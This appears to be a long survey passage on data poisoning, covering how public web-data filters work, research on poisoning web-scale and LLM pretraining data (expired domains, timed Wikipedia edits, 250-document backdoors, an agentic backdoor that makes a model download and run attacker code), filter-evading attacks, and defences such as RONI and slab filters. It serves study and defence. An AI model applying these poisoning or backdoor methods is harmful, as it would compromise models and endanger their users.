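A poisoner cannot add a new web page to a dataset that a developer has already collected, so a published dataset is mostly useful to them as a guide to the next one. It is a very good guide, because with trillions of tokens there is almost no sampling error. The remaining error comes from changes in the web from one year to the next and from any change the developer makes to the filter.

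### How FineWeb filters the web

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb in five steps:

1. They extracted the main text of each page and dropped menus and other boilerplate.
2. They discarded adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that broke rules on general quality and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
3. They removed near-duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.
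4. They applied most of the rules from an older dataset, C4. One of these discards pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
5. They discarded documents in which at most 12% of lines ended with punctuation, at least 10% of characters were in repeated lines, or at least 67% of lines were shorter than 30 characters.

The third step compares documents by their five-word sequences. It computes 112 hashes (short numerical fingerprints) for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight hashes in any group match. If the documents share a fraction $s$ of their sequences, each hash matches with probability $s$, so the probability of a duplicate verdict is

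$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This is 77% when $s = 0.75$ but only 5% when $s = 0.5$.

A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, adds a learned filter. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a small model on most of these scores to predict the score of any page, and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

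### Quality filters as anomaly detectors

Each rule in the fifth step works like a very simple anomaly detector. It measures one feature of a document and rejects the document if the value is beyond a threshold. To set the thresholds, Penedo and colleagues compared more than 50 statistics in a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. They looked for values that were more common in the worse version, rather than values that were unusual on the web.

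The filter behind DCLM-Baseline is even further from a pure anomaly detector, because it is a two-class classifier, like a spam filter. As *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains, its high-quality examples came from ELI5, which contains questions with plain-language answers, and OH-2.5, which contains instructions and responses for training chatbots. Its low-quality examples were ordinary web pages. The filter keeps the top-scoring 10% of the pages that passed earlier checks, and according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), only 2.1% of the original pool survives all the filtering. The rejected pages include many well-written, informative ones, possibly because news articles and other formats do not resemble answers to questions.

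"Normal" here means similar to text the developers chose, and most of the web is anomalous by that standard. Someone who knew only what a typical web page looks like could infer little about the contents of DCLM-Baseline. But open projects also publish their filtering tools, so an outsider can run them on any text and see the result, without having to guess the thresholds as they would with a private sanitization filter.

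These filters also do not retrain on each new batch of pages. An attacker therefore cannot shift them gradually, which is how the attack on the centroid detector works, and needs poison that passes the current filter.

### Knowing where and when developers collect data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do this. For the datasets in the study, the attacker needed to know which sources the developers used and when the developers copied them, but almost nothing about the content of normal data.

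Several large image datasets were published as lists of captions and web addresses, from which users downloaded the images. Some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so an attacker who knew only the published list could have bought those domains and supplied different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had targeted 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

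Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when Wikipedia copied it. Wikipedia copied articles in a fixed order on known dates, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would copy a given article. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. The estimate ignores bans and limits on editing.

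The maintainers of six image datasets added cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file, after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The check rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until trusted editors had corrected it, but they do not report that Wikipedia did either. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper lacked hashes.

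### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a larger model takes about the same number of documents as poisoning a smaller one. Researchers had usually described an attacker's share of pretraining data as a percentage, which implies that larger models take more. The team trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

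The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the fine-tuning of two existing models.

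The attack required almost no knowledge of the clean data. Each poisoned document began with an extract from a public text collection, followed by the trigger and random tokens, and the researchers did not tailor it to the rest of the training set. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so probably few or no clean examples trained the model to respond to it differently. The SpamBayes attacker, however, had to outweigh the legitimate messages that used the same words. Suciu and colleagues warned that what is missing from the attacker's data may still be present in the victim's, but an attacker who uses a rare phrase and a public corpus can be fairly sure that the phrase is rare or absent in both.

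Souly and colleagues added the poison directly to the training data, so it did not have to get past a filter. They also did not put the pretrained models through realistic safety training.

### Getting past the filters

In 2026, two studies measured how much poison would pass public filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a crawler will visit. They simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in archived pages, then applied the filters of Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open model Olmo 3. They multiplied three estimates: the share of pages with comments, the share of inserted comments that survived text extraction, and the share of the resulting pages that passed the filters.

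$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The estimated rate may be too high because it counts every page with comments. In their survey of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the filters as often as the rest, the rate would fall to about 0.03%.

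Graf and colleagues also tested whether access to the filters helps. They had a language model revise the comments repeatedly, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. Survival did not increase significantly, probably because the filters are applied to whole pages and the comments were short, so the rest of the page largely determined whether they survived. They did not test an attacker who uses published datasets to choose where to post, which might be a better use of what the attacker knows.

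Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters like those in a gibberish attack survived in about 1% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. When they poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with such claims, it chose the attacker's preferred company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points.

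Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI already use against web crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that look normal but often contain errors. The researchers found defects in about two thirds of the documents they checked by hand. They then ran its output and genuine material through their reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines:

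| Material | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM | Passed StarCoder2 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0% |

The poisoned text did better than unfiltered pages partly because only 28% of those pages were in English. When the filters rejected the poisoned text, it was usually because its format resembles technical documentation, and they rejected real documentation for the same reason. The code filter checked whether code was well formed but not whether it did what it should. Poison from three published attacks also passed the filters about as often as the clean text or code it was based on, within 6.4 percentage points. Poison may therefore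 need little more than the format of ordinary text or code, which anyone can copy, to pass as normal.

Some of this material has already reached public data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such tools in Common Crawl's snapshots from the first half of 2026. They also found one page in FineWeb, which came from an earlier snapshot. They did not train models on the tools' output, so its effect on models is unknown.

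### Data that outsiders cannot see

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations, human preferences and practical tasks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) described this data as usually private and tested whether a backdoor planted in the pretraining data survives the later training. Their attacker did not know the mix of clean data, the model's design or any details of the later training. The backdoor was meant to make a computer-operating model run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's code.

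They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, 0.1% of which were poisoned. After further training on clean data, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%. An attacker who uses the file path doesn't have to plant it, but does have to know what normally appears on the target's machines. A public training set may not provide that knowledge of the model's future inputs.

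This attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It still had some success on the largest model with about 500,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues added the poison after FineWeb's filters had run, so their success rates do not account for the chance that the filters would reject it.

Some pretraining data is not public. The developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral released the models but not their pretraining data, and Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. An outsider can still use Common Crawl to approximate the raw data, but not to approximate which parts of it were kept, which matters a great deal if a filter keeps only a few percent.

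An outsider may be able to buy the same licensed books and news archives that a developer uses, but often cannot tell which ones the developer has licensed and has little chance of adding to them. Anyone with an account may be able to contribute user feedback such as ratings, but without seeing what other users submit. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples may be able to both see the data and add to it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whose workforce an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

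## Attacks built on substitute data

A few attackers, such as contractors or users of an open dataset, can read the training sample itself. The rest have to collect similar data, train their own detector on it, design their poison against that detector, and hope that the poison also works on the real one. To measure how much this weakens the attack, researchers can run it twice, once with the real sample and once with a substitute. Many run it only with the real sample. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists several published attacks that assume full knowledge of the training set.

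### An attacker who has the whole clean set

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2021), the defender trains a linear classifier, for instance to separate spam from legitimate mail. The attacker sees every clean training example and the test set, and knows how the defender trains. The attacker can add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean ones and choose both their contents and their labels, a level of control that Huang and colleagues had thought unrealistic for a personal spam filter. The defender then uses an outlier filter to discard the most unusual 5% of each class from the combined data, and trains on the rest.

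Koh and colleagues grant that a real attacker might know less than they assume, but they want defences that hold even against an attacker who knows that much. They designed the poisoned data to pass five filters at once, since an attacker may not know which one the defender uses.

| Filter | Training examples it discards | Why the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Those far from the average of their class | The attacker calculates the averages and stays close enough |
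| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured along the line joining the two averages | The same |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The poison fits the model it is meant to produce |
| Main directions (SVD) | Those that the main directions of the data do not explain | Many similar examples pull the directions towards themselves |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Each poisoned example has others right beside it |

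How much the attacker needs to know about normal data depends on the filter. Passing the nearest-neighbour filter takes almost no such knowledge, because the neighbours are the attacker's own examples. For the distance and slab filters, the attacker needs the two class averages and the cut-offs. For the loss filter, the attacker has to predict the model the defender will train, which requires both data and knowledge of the training method.

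The poison barely moves the averages. If the attacker divides it between the classes in proportion to their size, each average shifts by at most $0.03/1.03$, or about 3%, of the distance to the furthest example the filter allows. The attacker can therefore calculate the averages from the clean data and treat them as fixed. Updating them during the attack raised the final error by only a few percentage points.

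In principle, an attacker can pack the poison together without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for this kind of classifier and a fixed filter whose allowed region is convex, an attacker can achieve any result using copies of only two distinct examples, one per class. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. Word counts must be whole numbers, and rounding tends to push examples away from the centre, so the attack allows for this in advance.

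To get past the loss filter, the attacker chooses in advance the bad model that they want the defender to learn:

1. They train a model on the clean data.
2. They find test examples that this model fits badly, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data and retrain. The resulting "decoy" makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well.
3. They look for poisoned examples that pass the filters and would make the defender's training settle on the decoy.

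Training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the model's parameters cancel out. Leaving aside the penalty that the defender puts on large weights, the poison must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}) = 0$$

where $\nabla\ell$, the gradient of an example's loss, represents its pull. The first sum depends on the clean training set, so this is where the attacker uses their knowledge of it.

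This is the KKT attack, named after the mathematical conditions for an optimum. The min-max attack also uses a decoy, but it repeatedly adds whichever permitted example the current model fits worst. The influence attack uses no decoy and adjusts the poisoned examples step by step to increase the test error. It took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron data, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

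The Enron training set had 4,137 messages, each represented by 5,116 word counts, so a 3% share of poison came to about 124 messages. The best attack raised the error from 3% to 24%, even against the best of the five filters. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets for which the same three researchers had proved limits on the harm in 2017.

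Both ways of evading the filters mattered. When the influence attack spread its poison out, the loss and SVD filters caught much of it and kept the error to 11% or less. Without a decoy, the min-max attack reached only 10% error against the loss filter.

### Taking some of the knowledge away

Koh and colleagues then repeated the Enron attacks without giving the attacker the test set. The attacker still had the clean training set and used it instead, choosing poison that would cause errors on the training messages.

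| Attack | Error, test set known | Error, test set unknown | Share of the added error lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | About a half |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | About a third |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | About a quarter |

The last column uses 3% as the error without poison. An attacker who wants to disrupt next month's mail cannot have the test set, so for them 19% is a better guide than the headline figure of 24%. They might do slightly better with extra messages from the same source. Koh and colleagues expect optimising against separate validation data to work better than reusing the training set, but not as well as having the test messages.

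The attacker may also be wrong about how the defender trains. The main attacks were designed for training that uses the hinge loss and finds the exact optimum. When the defender used the logistic loss instead, or stopped after a single pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. This filter evaluates examples using the model the defender actually trains, so poison that fits the attacker's predicted model may not fit that one. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a wider margin for this filter.

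A wrong guess about regularisation, the penalty on large weights, had mixed effects. When the penalty was a tenth of what the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the distance filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. Against that filter, a stronger penalty generally helped the attacker because it made the model less able to fit both the clean data and the small amount of poison.

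In all these tests the attacker used the real clean training set. Koh and colleagues did not test replacing it with similar data. They discuss this only in a footnote, where they say they expect it not to matter for sufficiently large training sets, because the attacks depend on the clean data mainly through its average gradient.

The equation for the KKT attack helps to show how large "sufficiently large" might be. An attacker with substitute data cancels the pull of their own data, and the difference between that and the pull of the real data remains. If the two samples contain $m$ and $n$ independent examples from the same distribution, the typical size of the remainder is

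$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{m}+\frac{V}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the individual gradients. Suppose that single gradients typically differ from the average by ten times the average's own length. With 4,137 examples on each side, as in the Enron data, about 22% of the clean data's pull would remain. With 25,000 on each side, as in the film reviews, about 9% would. The factor of ten is only an assumption, but it suggests that the expectation is more plausible for the reviews than for the Enron mail. The footnote also assumes similarly distributed data, so it does not cover an attacker whose data comes from a different office.

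### A second sample from the same pool

Xiao and colleagues tested an attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, using a substitute for the training sample. They collected 5,993 malicious files from Contagio, a malware collection, and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The defender trained on 300 files drawn at random, and the attacker used another 300 from the same pool as the substitute.

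Attackers added up to 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the final training set. This raised the error of a LASSO classifier from about 2% to 20%, with no substantial difference between attackers who had the real sample and those who had the substitute. Both kinds of attacker could also disrupt the choice of features. With less than 5% poison, the features LASSO ranked highest overlapped with its original choice little more than they would by chance, which is about eight in common when choosing 30 features out of 114.

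Deng and colleagues had proved that seeing the sample can make an attacker stronger against LASSO. The PDF results do not contradict this, since the theorem concerns specially constructed data and an adversary with a narrower aim. But the results suggest the advantage can be too small to notice in an ordinary experiment averaged over five runs.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the same comparison for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their three datasets covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each and trained on a third of them. They call the attacker with substitute data "black-box", although this attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm.

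One of their attacks optimises the poisoned examples step by step, while the other uses only some statistical properties of the data and a little access to the model. The table gives the error each attack caused when built on substitute data, divided by the error it caused when built on the real training set. A value below 1 means the substitute made the attack weaker. Ridge regression resembles LASSO but shrinks all the coefficients without setting most of them to zero.

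| Dataset | Optimised attack, LASSO | Optimised attack, ridge | Statistical attack, LASSO | Statistical attack, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In seven of the twelve cases the attack did more damage with the substitute. Not knowing the training data should not help an attacker, so these values probably reflect chance and the optimised attack's failure to always find the best poison. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1.02, so on average the substitute did not weaken the attack. The statistical attack varied less, staying within about 11% of its original strength. This makes sense because it uses only summary properties, which two samples from one source should share.

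The house price dataset gave the two most extreme results. It also had the most features, 275 after processing, for fewer than 500 training records. Jagielski and colleagues say that the exceptions need further investigation. The substitute records presumably came from the same three datasets. If so, the substitute set for house prices was small, because only about 1,000 of the 1,460 houses were outside the training set.

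### The right data and the wrong model

Muñoz-González and colleagues formally defined the attack with substitute data, but the only attackers with limited knowledge they tested were ones using the wrong learning algorithm. In their spam and ransomware tests, the attacker always had the defender's real training set of 100 examples, and another 400 to measure the poison's effect. An attacker with full knowledge, whose poison made up about 15% of the training data, raised the error of two linear spam classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%.

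Poison designed for one linear classifier worked almost equally well on the other. It did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Poison designed for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. In a small test on handwritten digits, poison designed for a linear classifier had no effect on a convolutional network. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reports similar findings from other studies: attacks carry over better when the attacker's model is about as complex as the victim's, and they are weaker when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the features.

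Compared with the PDF and regression results, these losses suggest that choosing the wrong kind of model can hurt an attacker more than having a different sample from the right source. The experiments used different data and attacks, so they do not establish how much more.

### Knowing part of the sample

An attacker might also have some of the real training examples, for instance if the defender mixes public data with private data. Suciu and colleagues tested such attackers in their FAIL experiments. One attacker had 70% of the victim's training set, and others had 80% of it plus further examples from the same distribution.

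Suciu and colleagues first tested evasion on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each attack changed an image until the attacker's copy of the network misread it as a chosen digit. With full knowledge of the victim's network, 80% of attacks succeeded. With only part of the training data, success fell to as low as 19%. Earlier researchers had reported over 80% for attackers with limited data. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the way those researchers had expanded the attacker's dataset, making the attacker's model a closer copy of the victim's.

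A fall to 19% is surprisingly large for an attacker who has most of the sample. The size of the drop may be specific to this kind of evasion. The attacker stops changing the image once it crosses their own model's boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the real model is enough to defeat the attack.

The attacker could easily be wrong about whether an attack had worked. When they could not see the outer pixels of the images, which made up 32% or 62% of the features, their attacks still succeeded on their own model but rarely on the victim's. Suciu and colleagues therefore report the attacker's perceived success separately from their actual success.

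StingRay, a poisoning attack, makes a classifier mislabel one chosen target. The attacker picks ordinary examples that resemble the target but belong to the class they want the classifier to give it, then adds some of the target's features to them. Against an Android malware detector, the attacker added ten features of a malicious app, such as the permissions it requests, to harmless apps. They could add up to 425 of these altered apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The attacker also used their own data to estimate how much the poison would harm the classifier's other decisions, because a visible drop in accuracy could reveal the attack.

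Suciu and colleagues report that the StingRay attack worked against four different systems, including when the attacker had only partial knowledge. Much of what the attack requires is easy to get, since the attacker typically has the target already and can find harmless apps without seeing the defender's training set.

### What the sample adds when a detector looks for clusters

The models in these comparisons are mostly classifiers or regressions. Bhargava's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), instead studies attacks on anomaly detectors, including a detector based on the clustering method DBSCAN. A training point is a "core" point if at least $k$ points lie within a distance $h$ of it. Core points within $h$ of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within $h$ of them. The detector treats anything outside the clusters as an anomaly.

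An attacker who wants the detector to accept an anomaly can build a bridge of harmless-looking points from the nearest cluster. If the gap is $d$ wide, this takes

$$k\left\lceil \frac{d}{2h} \right\rceil$$

points, because each batch of $k$ can extend the cluster by up to $2h$. The brackets mean rounding up. With $k = 30$ and $h = 0.4$, a gap of 1.0 takes two batches, or 60 points.

An attacker who knows the training sample may need fewer points of their own, because a few normal points may already lie in the gap. If ten are in useful places, the attacker needs to add only 50. Bhargava estimates this reduction from the probability that a normal point falls in the gap, assuming that distances from the centre of the cluster follow a bell curve.

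She tested this on standard datasets, including network intrusions and credit card fraud. For the intrusion and web-service data, she typically used about 700 normal training points. The formula without the saving overestimated the number of points needed, while the formula with it came close to the number that an attacker with full knowledge actually used. On average, the attacker had to control about 6% of the training data.

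This comparison involves no substitute dataset. The weaker attacker knows the distribution and the detector's parameters but not the positions of the normal points. They could use the same bell curve to work out how many normal points to expect in the gap. The method for this attacker also begins by finding the cluster point nearest to the anomaly, which requires information about the sample. An attacker who really knew only the distribution would have to guess where the cluster ends, and would probably add some extra points to be safe.

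### Random splits and independent sources

When researchers draw the real and substitute samples at random from one dataset, both come from the same distribution, so the experiment measures only the effect of having a different sample of limited size. Xiao and colleagues split their data this way, and Jagielski and colleagues probably did too. Their results are good evidence that a defender gains little by hiding the particular examples in an ordinary training set. But an attacker who collects data independently may have a biased source, so the results don't show that data from another company or another year would work as well.

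*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot learn the training points or the model's parameters, but has a separate dataset from the same distribution. Assuming the same distribution is reasonable when attacker and defender both collect from the same public source. For example, a maker of PDF malware detectors might train partly on a public malware collection that an attacker could also download. The harmless files are harder to match, because documents found on the web may differ from the invoices and reports that a company's employees open.

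A random split can give the attacker more than knowledge of the distribution. Suppose someone tested the footnote by Koh and colleagues by randomly dividing the Enron mail into one half for the defender and one for the attacker. A thread of four messages would have a one in eight chance of ending up entirely in one half, and a thread of ten about a 0.2% chance. Since most of the Enron messages belong to threads, the attacker would see many of the same names, projects and subject lines as the defender, and these rare words are the hardest to learn from another source. Keeping each thread in one half would remove this advantage, and dividing the mail by employee would make the test harder still.

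Random splits also mix data from different periods, so an attacker's substitute files can be as recent as the defender's, or more recent, and the attacker does not have to cope with old data. Severi and colleagues partly avoided this in their study of network traffic, because the attacker's data and the victim's came from different recordings. But the test traffic came from the attacker's recording, so the attacker's data differed slightly from the victim's training set but closely matched the traffic that the classifier would later face.

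The choice among independent sources can matter a great deal, as it did when attackers of SpamBayes used a Usenet word list instead of a dictionary. Labels can also go out of date. Suciu and colleagues built 19,632 poisoned Android apps from apps that a public dataset listed as harmless, and submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs. For 7,785 of them (40%), the underlying app now counted as malicious, probably because antivirus programs had learned to recognise it since the dataset was made. An attacker who relied on the old labels would have wasted those poisoned apps, because the defender would have labelled them as malware. Of the rest, 89% passed as harmless.

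An attacker with a narrow goal can use a poorer source of data. Koh and colleagues point out that their attacks require knowledge of the model and the training set because the attacks are meant to cause errors across the whole distribution with very little poison. Attackers who plant a backdoor often need to know much less. In one backdoor attack by Chen and colleagues, the trigger was a particular type of sunglasses, and the attacker added pictures from an external dataset without knowing anything about the victim's training set.

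## Defences that rely on secret or untouched data

A defender usually gains little by hiding its training sample, because an attacker with good substitute data has little need of it. Separately, a defender may benefit from having data that no attacker can alter. This property is called integrity, and it is unrelated to an integrity attack, which gets malicious inputs accepted. Data can be secret and still lack integrity. Strangers cannot read a private mailbox, for example, but they can add to its contents by sending messages. A published dataset with a cryptographic hash for every file has integrity even though anyone can read it.

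### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence for SpamBayes called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures how much harm a new message would do, using mail that the defender already has:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing labelled mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second filter on the same 20 plus the new message.
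3. Count how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh samples and average the differences.
5. Leave the new message out of training if it causes substantially more errors.

The training sets are tiny so that a single message can have a visible effect. Half of the 20 messages are spam, so adding one dictionary-attack message puts every word on its list into one of 11 spam messages, or 9% of the spam. If a word had appeared in one of the ten legitimate messages and in no spam, its score before smoothing rises from 0 to about 0.48, and SpamBayes stops treating it as evidence of legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, one attack message would barely change the score of a word that was equally common in legitimate mail.

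Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between these values therefore caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

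RONI could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future message, such as a competitor's bid. If few of the validation messages mention the competitor's products or staff, training on the attack message changes few classifications, so the defender may not see its effect in existing mail. The attack can succeed even when the validation mail is secret and completely clean, because the attacker knows something about a future message that this mail does not contain. A company that expects bids could add old ones to its validation mail, but this would protect only the kinds of message it had thought of.

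RONI depends on the existing mail being free of attack messages. If 1% of that mail is attack messages, a random training set of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of the five training sets does. Comparisons that use such a set understate the harm a new attack message would do, because the first attack message in the set has already caused most of that harm.

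Secrecy would help RONI only a little. An attacker with similar mail can run the same test, shorten the word list until each message does no more harm than ordinary spam, and send more messages to compensate. RONI tests messages one at a time, so it would not detect their combined effect. Nelson and colleagues did not test an attacker who did this.

They did test a defence that needs neither secret nor untouched data. It trains the filter on half of the training set and uses the other half to choose new thresholds for "legitimate" and "spam". The idea is that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages, so legitimate mail should still score lower than spam. With the new thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. Users would still have to sort most of their spam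 by hand.

### Filters that the attacker knows but cannot change

A defender can also fit a filter to a clean initial dataset and then apply it to all later data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows this filter exactly, including its threshold, but cannot alter it.

They study a linear classifier that updates its parameters $\theta$ after every example it accepts. With the logistic loss, the update is

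$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y\,\mathbf{x}}{1+e^{\,y\,\theta_t^{\top}\mathbf{x}}}$$

where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The denominator is always positive, so each example moves the parameters in the direction of $y\,\mathbf{x}$. An attacker who wants to move them in some other direction needs the filter to accept an example that points that way.

Suppose a single feature $x$ averages 3 for spam ($y = +1$) and $-3$ for legitimate mail ($y = -1$). The filter accepts examples within 2 of their class average. Accepted spam lies between 1 and 5, and accepted legitimate mail between $-5$ and $-1$, so $y\,x$ is always positive. The classifier's weight can therefore only increase, and no amount of poison can reverse it. If the filter instead accepts examples within 4 of the average, the attacker can send as many examples as they need at $-1$ with the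 label "spam", and each one pushes the weight down.

Wang and colleagues prove that both situations also occur with many features. In what they call the easy regime, a simple attack brings the model as close as the attacker likes to the one they want, and the number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the hard regime, no number of examples is enough. They compare three filters:

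- **Length:** This filter accepts any example whose features are not too large overall. It is always in the easy regime, because it accepts small examples pointing in every direction.
- **Distance to the class average:** This filter is in the easy regime once its threshold exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer of the two class averages.
- **Slab:** This filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two averages, and can stay in the hard regime with a looser threshold.

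A rough calculation shows the slab filter's advantage. With 100 independent features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 from the average of its class. If the two class averages lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 3, a distance filter loose enough to accept typical examples also accepts examples on the other class's side. Along the line between the averages, however, the standard deviation is only 1, so a slab filter with a threshold of 2 accepts about 95% of normal examples and rejects the ones that would reverse the classifier.

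In experiments on four datasets, the attacker tried to reverse the classifier completely with 80 to 200 poisoned examples. The slab filter could remain in the hard regime while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. It also did best in a second experiment, in which poison made up 10% of the stream and the researchers counted errors on clean examples throughout training. In that experiment, a threshold that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data usually worked best. Stricter filters discarded so much clean data that the classifier learned slowly, which left it more exposed to the poison that got through.

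The difficulty of the task also mattered. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, clean examples quickly undid the damage. On film reviews with 100 features, a weak filter let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues also constructed two extreme cases with the length filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. With a single feature, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features, where each clean example carried information about only one of them, the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million.

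These results seem to conflict with those of Koh and colleagues, whose poison passed the slab filter and seriously damaged a spam classifier. This is partly because the proof rules out only certain final models, such as a complete reversal. An attacker can settle for a less ambitious model that still makes many mistakes, and the slab filter does not restrict most of the other directions. Koh and colleagues' defender also trained differently, fitting the model to the whole dataset at once. Wang and colleagues adapted one of Koh and colleagues' attacks to their own classifier, and it was ineffective. Their favourable conclusion about the slab filter therefore applies mainly to models that learn from each example once, as it arrives.

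Wang and colleagues assume the attacker already knows the filter exactly, so substitute data would not help. The attacker would gain much more from changing the initial dataset, which sets both the averages and the threshold.

### Distance to trusted examples

Checking data by hand takes a lot of work, but a defender may be able to check a small part of it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed using this trusted part to filter the rest. They regard RONI as too slow for many applications because it retrains the model for every example.

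Their method divides the trusted data by class and fits an outlier detector to each part. One of these detectors measures the distance from a new example to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour. The defender sets a threshold for each class so that, for instance, 99% of the trusted examples would pass, and discards any new example whose score exceeds it.

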